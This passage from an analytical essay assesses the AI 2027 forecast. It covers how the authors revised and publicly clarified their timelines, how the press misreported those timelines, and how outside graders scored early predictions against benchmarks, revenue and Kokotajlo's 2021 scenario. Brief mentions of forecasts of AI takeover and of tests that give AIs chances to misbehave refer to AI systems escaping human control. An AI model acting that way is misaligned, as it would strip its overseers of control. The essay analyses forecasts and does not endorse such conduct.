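The authors partly answered this in their April post, where they explained why they gave company researchers' predictions little weight. Giving more weight to an outside team with access to internal records is sensible. But that doesn't fully explain the August forecast. By then the authors had seen Anthropic's survey result of 4x and very fast revenue growth, and their chance of under 4% left little room for the companies being right. Anthropic's estimate of at least 1.5x, published in September, also gave them a reason to revise before November.

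A large jump in a forecast can be reasonable if the evidence was unlikely enough. In an invented example, a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 15% chance before a report and would raise it to 55% if the report found a large speedup. If that finding had a 4% chance, the estimate after any other finding must average about 13% to keep the overall average at 15%. Most findings would therefore barely change the estimate, but a rare one would change it a lot. The November jump is consistent with this reasoning, so Mowshowitz's better objection is to the 4% probability assigned to the finding.

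Agreement among forecasters in November is weaker support than it looks because their views were not fully independent. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that simply extrapolating the acceleration would give superintelligence within a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. They were reacting to the same METR report, and Cotra had received comments on her article from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt.

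A more specific reason for doubt is that Anthropic's research may have sped up because it had more chips. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes colleagues and others who noted that spending on computing power was growing even faster than capabilities. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tests this idea with a model by Greenblatt:

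software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles the computing power for its experiments, progress doubles, and the added labor alone accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. METR found that training compute had not started growing faster, but experiments use separate computing power, so this finding does not show whether companies are adding more for experiments.

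If AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, its contribution was below 1.45x, not the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used. The AI Futures Model's February 2027 date would no longer be supported, because they used the 1.7x figure to select the simulations behind it. The extrapolation of research taste would be less affected, since it uses the overall rate of progress whatever the cause. But its dates of July and September 2027 would depend on Anthropic continuing to expand its research compute as quickly as before.

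## Public corrections and disputes over the 2027 date

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said publicly that AI was progressing more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Critics said the scenario had been postponed, and in January 2026 several news outlets reported that he had delayed his forecast by years. The authors replied that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their medians had been somewhat later. They added notes to their published texts but did not change the story or its title. Before the end of 2026 they were forecasting 2027 again.

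### Overtaken before publication

Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when the team began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his main reason was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic had developed for the scenario's timelines supplement. The scenario's lead author therefore already thought the story was probably too fast when it was published. The team disclosed this but did not rewrite the story, and Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

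The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, dealt with the same problem by revising its AI scenarios. It began work on them in August 2024, updated them as major developments occurred, and set a cutoff for new content in April 2025. One of the 25 factors it initially listed as possible influences on the future of AI was the result of the US presidential election, which was decided in November 2024, three months into the project.

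Revision was probably easier for CFG than it would have been for Kokotajlo's team. CFG reduced its list to nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI makes research at least three times as fast, and built its scenarios from combinations of them. News can change one condition without affecting the others, but changing the date of the first breakthrough in *AI 2027* means changing the dates of nearly everything after it.

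A stated cutoff also helps later graders, because it lets them separate what the authors forecast from what they already knew.

### "Somewhat slower"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that events seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", a small change from August, when he had given the end of 2029 as his median.

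In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated the statement as a retreat. When the scenario came out, he had called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thought its events conceivable but far less likely than some other future. Since then, he wrote, Vice President Vance had mentioned it, *The New York Times* had praised it, and popular podcasts had discussed it with very little dissent. He argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and was rebuilding its economy at enormous expense, around an idea that never had sound analysis behind it. He also thought such scenarios worked as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe AGI is close.

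According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy advisor at the White House, was angry that he had been misled. An official has good reason to complain, because governments must choose between measures that take effect within two years and measures that take ten, and a date of 2027 favors the faster ones. An official who relied on the title could have spent money and political support on the wrong measures. Few officials will look for a forecaster's median in a co-author's blog post, and the correction reached them as a brief public remark.

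Marcus was right about the scenario's reach, and his criticism did not depend on hindsight. But the authors agreed with him that events would probably not unfold as they had described. Lifland had said that every added detail made the story less likely, and Alexander had called it a fast case from the start. The claim about the economy is harder to defend, because Dean based his spending forecast partly on budgets that technology companies had already announced, and those budgets cannot have been a response to *AI 2027*.

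Marcus also overstated how far Kokotajlo had come to agree with him. He wrote that Kokotajlo now shared his view that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 means roughly even odds. Marcus himself predicted that AGI would not arrive in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and he did so with more confidence than the authors had ever expressed about 2027. Checking his prediction will require agreement on what counts as AGI.

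### The headlines of January 2026

A second round of news reports followed the release of the AI Futures Model on 31 December. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine *Inc.* wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline.

In its clarification, published on 27 January, AI Futures Project accused these and other outlets of substantial errors. Some had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027. Several had compared the old mode with a date from the new model that was not a mode. They had also mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

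The date on the website came from a single run of the model with every setting at its median value, so it was not a median either. Such a run can differ a great deal from the median of many simulations. In a hypothetical project with two steps, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years, a run with both steps at their two-year medians takes four years. But the median for the whole project is ten years, because four of the nine equally likely combinations take four years or less and the other five take ten or more.

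Voss (2026) was still repeating the mistakes in October 2026, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. The table compares these dates with the medians in the clarification, counting a year without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's forecast, according to Voss | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
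| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The year 2034 seems to come from the model website, where July 2034 was the default date for superintelligence. If so, Voss's seven-year delay is the gap between the team's most likely date and a date based on Lifland's settings. By the time Voss repeated it, Kokotajlo had twice moved his dates earlier, in April and August.

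The authors accepted part of the blame, admitting that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode "very prominently" and that people other than journalists had been confused as well. They switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and published a history of both men's medians. By their reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by the end of 2020, so the largest changes in his forecast had been toward earlier dates.

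One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* thought the facts or arguments behind each revision would be more interesting than the dates. Lifland pointed to his notes, where he attributed a two-year delay in July 2025 partly to corrections to the team's own model. A forecaster who finds a mistake in a model can move the date by years without any new evidence about AI progress, even though a headline about the delay suggests that AI has slowed down.

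### Notes on a frozen text

AI Futures Project responded mostly by adding to its texts, and it marked most of the additions.

| Text | Change | How readers can tell |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, foreword | Note explaining that 2027 was the mode | Dated 22 November 2025 |
| The same note | New link to the latest forecasts | Only from the link's address |
| AI Futures Model website | Default settings changed from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's | January clarification |
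| January clarification | Note at the top pointing to the April 2026 update | The note itself |
| February grading | Later note | Dated |
| *AI 2027*, story and title | None | – |

In the foreword's note, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their medians had been "somewhat longer" than 2027, which covers both Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031. They linked the phrase to an explanation of skewed distributions, but giving the two years would have been more informative. Someone also changed the note after its stated date without marking the edit. Its link to the latest forecasts has the date 26 January 2026 in the address, two months after the note. The edit did no harm, but in September 2026 the link still led to the January forecast. The authors had published two updates since then, so readers who followed the link got dates that the authors no longer believed.

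Silently editing the story itself would have done far more damage, and nobody could have detected the change without an old copy of the site. Suppose that in November 2025 the authors had stretched the scenario's timeline so that AI automated coding at the start of 2029 instead of 2027. The time from publication to that milestone would have grown from 21 months to 45. Progress that the February graders measured at 65% of the scenario's pace would then have measured about 140%, making a forecast that had been too fast look too cautious.

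The authors could also have withdrawn the scenario. That would have addressed Marcus's complaint most directly, because officials and journalists might have stopped citing it. But journals retract papers when the data are false or the analysis is invalid, and a forecast for 2027 had not yet failed in November 2025. Withdrawal would also have removed the figures for revenue and computing power, many of which turned out to be close. A dated note keeps the scenario and its figures available for grading, but only people who open the page will see the note, and many people know *AI 2027* only by its title.

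### What a year in the title promises

Within weeks, readers were treating the title as a prediction. In May 2025 *The New York Times* published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The authors' wording gave readers reason to treat 2027 as a prediction. In the foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten begins with "we think" and describes superhuman coding in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. He asks only in the next paragraph whether the team really expects things to move that fast, and answers "Sort of no". In August 2026, Lifland told Filan that the team had tried to depict the timing it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the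 mode.

Though real, the distinction is a weak defense of the title, because the most likely year can still be improbable. That year can also stay 2027 while the rest of the distribution moves years later. The chance that AGI arrives by a given date is much more useful for planning a budget or a law.

Kokotajlo later wrote that the team had held a survey on possible titles, in which his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. In hindsight, he thought only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. One critic replied that most of the scenario is about how and when powerful AI arrives, and very little of it is about what superintelligence looks like. Others defended including the year because it made the title memorable and drew more attention to the scenario.

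Another argument for keeping 2027 in the title is that the year will hardly matter. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will object to the title, and if AI still looks like an ordinary technology, a title with 2029 in it would not have saved the authors' reputation. This argument leaves out the possibility that the takeoff comes in 2029 or 2030, which would make a later year right or nearly right. In November 2025, Kokotajlo expected something close to this.

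Graders compare the story's dated events and figures with reality, which is a strong reason to leave the story unchanged, but they do not need the title. The authors could have added a subtitle such as "a fast scenario" at any time, with a dated note, without changing any grade. They do not seem to regret naming a scenario after a year, since the project has published a later one called *AI 2040*.

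### Back to 2027

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced their new forecast under the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. This title, like the scenario's, was more definite than the forecast itself. They thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, but gave only a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything by the end of that year. In a discussion published by Patel (2026) on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might come in 2028 or 2029.

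Others again restated these probabilities as a date. Patel wrote in his introduction to the episode that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". The economics writer Tadepalli (2026) quoted the range of 35% to 65% correctly in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, but then summarized it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027.

Press coverage was mixed. The Chinese site ifeng.com ran a headline about a former OpenAI researcher changing his mind, but the article compared forecasts for the same milestone, which many of the January reports had failed to do. Its one-line summary was less accurate, describing the forecast as five months earlier than before. Five months was the calculated lead over *AI 2027*, and the authors' own dates had moved further. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought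 superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Mother Jones was more skeptical, reporting that most people in AI safety still expected the extreme risks to be a few years away. It contrasted METR's findings with new OpenAI research that found only a small increase in the rate at which the company's models were improving.

The most detailed objections came from people who took the forecasters seriously. Naam considers the forecasters' charts badly misleading, but he called the forecasters themselves honest and in many cases "stunningly accurate", and excused their errors because real-world data had not existed when they built their models. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's report but became less comfortable doing so. He argued that the report covers only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate its own development but expect progress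 to stall afterwards for lack of data from other fields, and METR had not studied that later stage. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Yet he also gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that even this chance was high enough to require a serious plan.

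Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it assumes that the decisive events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. This advice also answers the complaint attributed to Krishnan. An official who followed it would not have had to choose in 2025 between the date in the title and the median forecast, and would have had less to undo when the authors changed their dates.

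## Outside checks and what early accuracy shows

In October 2025, four months before *AI 2027* published its own grading, a LessWrong forum user concluded that the world was running "weeks, not months" behind the scenario. Commenters calculated from the same test scores that progress was 20% to 60% slower than forecast. Later outside graders instead counted how many of the scenario's claims had come true. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which covers the years up to 2026, offers a longer record to judge him by.

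### Weeks late or a third slower

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a LessWrong post, goes through the claims for mid-2025 in order and takes August as the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, scored 62% on OSWorld against a forecast of 65%, and 82% on SWE-bench Verified against a forecast of 85%. On 3 October a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld by making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them.

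Both comparisons depend on what is counted. The forecast referred to the original OSWorld, whose developers had since fixed faults in it and moved to a new version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator scored 38% on the old and 31% on the new, so it is unclear which version is easier. The 82% on SWE-bench came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing one. Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 80% by that method in August. The official graders used Opus 4.1's score without parallel attempts, 74.5%, and recorded a clear miss.

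Commenters objected that a few weeks is a large delay for a forecast only four or five months old. The table expresses three of their calculations as a pace.

| Calculation | Pace |
|---|---|
| The scores due in August arrived after about five months instead of four | 0.8x |
| SWE-bench scores rose by 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five | 0.67x |
| At the rate since May, SWE-bench scores would reach 85% after 13 months instead of five | 0.38x |

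The LessWrong user replied that even progress 33% slower than forecast would only delay the scenario's most dramatic events from January to August 2027. That calculation adds 33% to the time. But 33% slower means about two thirds of the forecast speed, so everything would take 50% longer and the events would move to November.

The middle pace in the table is close to the 65% the authors later published for 15 predictions. The agreement is mostly luck, because it depends on a single benchmark and on counting parallel attempts.

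### Counting claims

The largest outside grading covers 53 predictions, and *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) reports the results after a year. The tracker's maintainer helps organizations adopt AI and has no connection to the forecast's authors. AI agents search for evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each change of status by hand. Each prediction has its own page, which lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status.

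In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The maintainer added up the first three groups and reported that 27 of 53, or 51%, were doing well. The percentage depends heavily on what goes into the denominator:

| Predictions counted | Share confirmed, ahead or on track |
|---|---|
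| All 53 | 51% |
| The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| The 31 with a clear verdict | 87% |

The maintainer considered 51% broadly in line with the authors' 65%. But the first number is a share of claims and the second is a speed, so their closeness means little. The two kinds of score can give opposite impressions of the same events. Suppose a scenario contains ten events, due every two months from month 2 to month 20, and all of them happen in the right order but late:

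| Real pace | Events that happened on time | Events that happened by month 20 | Events that happened by month 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95x | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.65x | 0 | 6 | 10 |

If a grader counts every predicted event that has happened so far, the slower world scores 60% in month 20 and 100% a year later, although its pace never changed. Counting only the events that happened on time gives both worlds zero, even though one of them followed the scenario almost exactly. Counts also include claims that have no rate of progress to measure, such as a claim that companies will train their models to follow a written specification. A count is therefore better for checking whether the scenario is right about the direction of events, and a measure of pace is better for adjusting its dates.

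The maintainer's main finding was that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. Most of the predicted capabilities were behind schedule, while several predicted developments in safety, security and government were ahead of it. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers. The scenario has Agent-2 doing this in early 2027, about a year later. Friction between AI companies and the US Department of Defense also came earlier than predicted.

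But finding software flaws is also a capability, so the pattern depends partly on how the maintainer sorted the predictions. AI reached the predicted hacking ability early and the predicted scores on the SWE-bench coding tests late. When a reader questioned the claim, the maintainer narrowed the late group to SWE-bench, the RE-Bench research tasks, the research multiplier and the size of training runs, and agreed that some headline benchmarks looked roughly on time.

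The blog review that misread the 17% pace of AI's research speedup used the official grades instead of new ones. Its writer had a good reason to weight the predictions by importance, but put most of the weight on the one whose outcome nobody can observe directly, as Lifland pointed out in reply.

### What the 2021 scenario got right

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly. Alexander introduced *AI 2027* by claiming that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then admitted that this was not literally true.

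In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo year by year. The table compares some of the story's more checkable claims with what happened, mostly as Collier and Kokotajlo described it.

| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and intellectuals consider them shallow | Correct |
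| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | Roughly correct. OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $2 billion. |
| 2024 | The United States and China are in a "chip battle", with export controls | Correct, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong. Most factories were late and the shortage grew worse. |
| 2024 | AI-written propaganda spreads through politics | Apparently wrong |
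| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Correct |
| 2025 | Researchers give AIs contrived chances to misbehave, with confusing results | Correct |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Correct |
| 2026 | The same assistants play video games with their users | Wrong. Processing the images costs too much. |
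| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Correct, and probably too low |
| 2026 | The internet has split into four ideological territories | Wrong |

The correct claims about technology are impressive for 2021. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and that developers would combine models into larger systems that act as agents. He told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step each time, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

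### The misdated and failed claims

Astral Codex Ten counts the export controls as misdated because the United States imposed them in late 2022, not mid-2024. But the story gives no month. In its chapter on 2024, the two countries "are in a full-on chip battle now", which describes an ongoing conflict rather than its start, and that conflict did exist by 2024. A grader can fairly call the claim correct or two years late.

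The story was wrong about when AI would play Diplomacy well, but its more important mistake was about how useful AI assistants would be developed. An AI called Cicero played at a high level in 2022, three years earlier than the story predicted, though Kokotajlo recalled that its opponents did not know they were facing a machine and could probably have manipulated it if they had. In the story, the techniques that developers invent for Diplomacy produce the useful AI assistants of 2026. The assistants did arrive when he predicted, but developers built them by training models on problems in mathematics, programming and web research. A milestone in *AI 2027* could likewise arrive on schedule even if the scenario is wrong about its causes, and a forecaster who is wrong about causes has less basis for predicting what comes next.

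The predictions about propaganda are the largest failure because they fill much of the chapters on 2024 and 2026. Kokotajlo expected campaigns and governments to train AI to shift people's opinions, and rival political groups to end up on separate internets. In one passage, a Christian coalition builds its own email service, social network and payment system. He was extrapolating from 2021, when technology companies seemed to him to be influencing public debate through their moderation decisions. The companies then did less of this, and some changed political sides.

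He concedes he was probably wrong but says he has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect. People who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, so AI propaganda might be widespread without anyone having measured it. Graders can be much surer about the separate internets, because those would be easy to see.

Kokotajlo was also wrong about how quickly companies could build chip factories. Collier asked whether people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate delays in the physical world. Kokotajlo rejected the general point, since he had predicted no acceleration in economic growth and had underestimated the number of chatbot users. He also called his claims about chips "insufficiently quantitative to really judge". *AI 2027* did better on chips. Dean's forecast of the leading company's chips for 2025 came within about 10% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

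### Few figures and many sentences

*What 2026 Looks Like* contains only a handful of numbers about AI systems, and most are hard to score. For example, it predicts that the largest models in 2023 will have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, but developers rarely publish this number. The predictions about size are also inconsistent, because in the story nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, yet in 2025 models "are trillions of parameters big already".

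For 2024, the story puts the largest training run at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.5 times the *AI 2027* team's estimate for GPT-4. But Dean thought OpenAI's 2024 computing budget was consistent with a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times the story's figure. The forecast was close if it refers to models the public could use by then, and much too low if OpenAI spent 2024 on a run that large. Kokotajlo also estimated that a model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million in 2025. Nobody can check that estimate against a price list, because it combines cheaper chips with better algorithms.

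The verbal claims are easier to grade, but they leave graders more room to be generous. "The hype is building" was true of AI in almost every year since 2021. Other claims are specific enough to be wrong. The story refers to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Kamala Harris lost. It also predicts that by 2025 an AI will have written most of a popular LessWrong post, and neither Collier nor Kokotajlo could remember one.

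An outside grader scored the chapters for 2022 to 2024 claim by claim in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Chapter | Claims | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 (78%) | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 (44%) | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 claims, 19 were fully correct, nine were partly correct and seven were wrong. (The post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) The share that was fully correct fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The samples are small, and the propaganda claims probably account for part of the fall. Even so, someone who judged the story by its first year would have overestimated its later accuracy.

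Selection may also make the record look better. Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop on stories of this kind, and readers in 2026 are more likely to look back at one that proved accurate. But the correct predictions are too specific for selection to explain all of the accuracy.

*What 2026 Looks Like* stops before AIs take over. In a later comment, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 included a takeover that year, but he stopped because he found it difficult to write. His median forecast for advanced AI at the time was around 2029. The story's good record therefore covers only the years before the takeoff, as does the record of *AI 2027* so far.

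### AI 2027 against 421 other forecasters

Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Five of the survey's measures also appear in *AI 2027*, though the dates differ.

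| Measure | Survey median, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | Outcome, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 85% in mid-2025 | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 65% in mid-2025, 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 85% in early 2026 | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue | $16 billion (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) | $18 billion (leading company) | $30.4 billion for the three, about $20 billion for OpenAI |

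*AI 2027* did clearly better on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. On OSWorld, a straight line between the scenario's two figures gives about 77% at the end of 2025, which is four or five points too high, while the survey's median was almost 13 points too low. On SWE-bench the scenario did worse, since its forecast was more than ten points too high at its own deadline and the survey's was seven. The survey was also slightly closer on RE-Bench, where a straight line from the score of about 0.6 at publication gives roughly 1.2. (The outcome there comes from one model on only five of the seven tasks.)

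*AI 2027* had an advantage over the survey, especially on revenue, because it was published about three months later. The survey told respondents that the three companies had combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024, and the actual total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the stated value. The same growth from the correct value would have given about $22 billion, still 28% too low. The outdated starting value therefore explains much of the twofold underestimate, and the rest comes from underestimating growth. *AI 2027* started from a more recent figure for OpenAI and came within about 10% of the result.

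Both sets of forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* has since called public attention its biggest error.

Respondents could also add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did, so respondents were much too confident about revenue. Nobody can test the scenario this way, because it gives a single value for each of these measures. A forecast of 85% on SWE-bench would have covered the result with a range of 70% to 90%, but not with a range of 82% to 88%.

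*AI 2027* did somewhat better than the median respondent on the shared measures, three to two by this count, though it had fresher data. Most of the people it beat also expected very powerful AI within 15 years, so the result gives little information about how its authors compare with forecasters who expect it much later.

### From early figures to later events

The best reason to trust the later forecasts more after accurate figures for 2025 is that the takeoff depends on the revenue, data centers and coding ability those figures describe. If revenue had stalled at $8 billion or AI had stopped improving at computer tasks, the events of 2027 would have been much less likely.

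However, the figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends. That takes only modest skill, but many people who make predictions about AI don't show it. The survey's respondents were off by half on revenue and by 20 points on Cybench. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%. A commenter on the LessWrong check therefore overstated how easy the year was by writing that the authors made their mid-2025 forecasts in early to mid-2025, when even a committed skeptic would hardly have missed by more.

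A stronger objection is that people with very different views of 2027 expected much the same from 2025. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of the *AI 2027* team wrote jointly with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until AI systems become far more general and capable than today's. If both sides expect the same developments in the early years, accurate early forecasts cannot show which side is right.

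One skeptic who commented on the LessWrong check expected roughly what the scenario depicts until the start of 2027, and disagreed with it only from Agent-2 onward, when AI research no longer needs human input. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a programmer predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not outperform most coders or AI researchers and would not substantially speed up software projects. Lifland replied in the comments that he agreed with most of the programmer's predictions in the median case.

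In the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Those with later dates scored slightly higher, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Accuracy on the 2025 questions therefore did not distinguish people with shorter timelines from those with longer ones, although few respondents in the comparison gave dates after 2040.

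The explosive and gradual views may still lead to different predictions before 2027. The blog reviewer first wrote that the two views "do not diverge" in their predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that this would rule out any early evidence. He expected some, but thought people would need to interpret it carefully and might fail to update. The reviewer then changed the sentence to say that the views do not diverge much. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic supports Lifland, since a large effect of AI on research is hard to reconcile with the programmer's forecast. The estimate is a single contested measurement, but it is much more relevant to the takeoff than another year of accurate revenue forecasts would be.

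The takeoff also involves more steps than the early period. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 story but covers more technological transitions, including AIs that keep learning after their release, entirely new model designs and the intelligence explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong check explained why a chain of steps tends to run late if the story gives each one its most likely duration. If five steps each most likely take two months but take three on average, the story allows ten months for something that takes 15 on average. Lifland replied that the team had not strictly given each step its most likely duration and had also tried to make the overall course feel plausible.

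### How large should the update be?

Bayes' rule quantifies these arguments. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reader multiplies the claim's odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose that in April 2025 a reader gives a 20% chance to a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* before 2030, which is odds of 0.25. The reader thinks the accuracy later seen in the early figures would be 60% likely if such a takeoff is coming and 40% likely if it is not. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375, a probability of 27%. The table compares this with other possible evidence, also using invented probabilities.

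| Evidence | Chance if a takeoff is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early figures roughly right | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Early figures badly wrong | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 14% |
| AI triples the speed of algorithmic progress by early 2027 | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

Only the middle two columns are in dispute. A reader who thinks a gradualist would have expected much lower revenue and weaker coding agents can defend a ratio of 3, which gives 43%. The joint essay and the survey's result for short and long timelines suggest a ratio closer to 1. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should count, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

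Many of the scenario's figures follow from the same assumptions about chips and spending, so ten correct figures may provide little more evidence than one or two. Multiplying the ratio once for every correct figure would wrongly treat them as independent. Ten independent figures with a ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 58 and raise a probability of 20% to 94%.

### Milestones for someone else's forecast

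If a forecast gives no early figures, readers have nothing to check it against until its date arrives. Anthropic forecast that powerful AI, which it describes as matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027, but did not say what should happen before then. Ryan Greenblatt supplied his own intermediate milestones so that others could check during 2026 whether progress was on track for that date.

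As an invented example, suppose powerful AI in March 2027 requires a time horizon of 2,000 hours, and the horizon in November 2025 is two hours. The horizon must double ten times in 16 months, or once every seven weeks. By July 2026, halfway through, it should have reached 64 hours. If it is only 16 hours by then, progress is two doublings behind, and observers know this eight months before the deadline.

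The weakness is that Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the milestones for Anthropic's date. The company could accept that progress had missed them and still keep its date, for instance by arguing that growth would speed up late. The example assumes a constant doubling time, but if most of the growth came in the last few months, there would be much less of it by July. Readers can rule out that defense only if the forecaster commits to a path in advance, as Kokotajlo's team did.

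Graders can make a similar commitment by stating what evidence would reverse their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that also predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. For *AI 2027*, the most useful such commitment would cover the research speedup in early 2027 and fix how to measure it before anyone knows the result.
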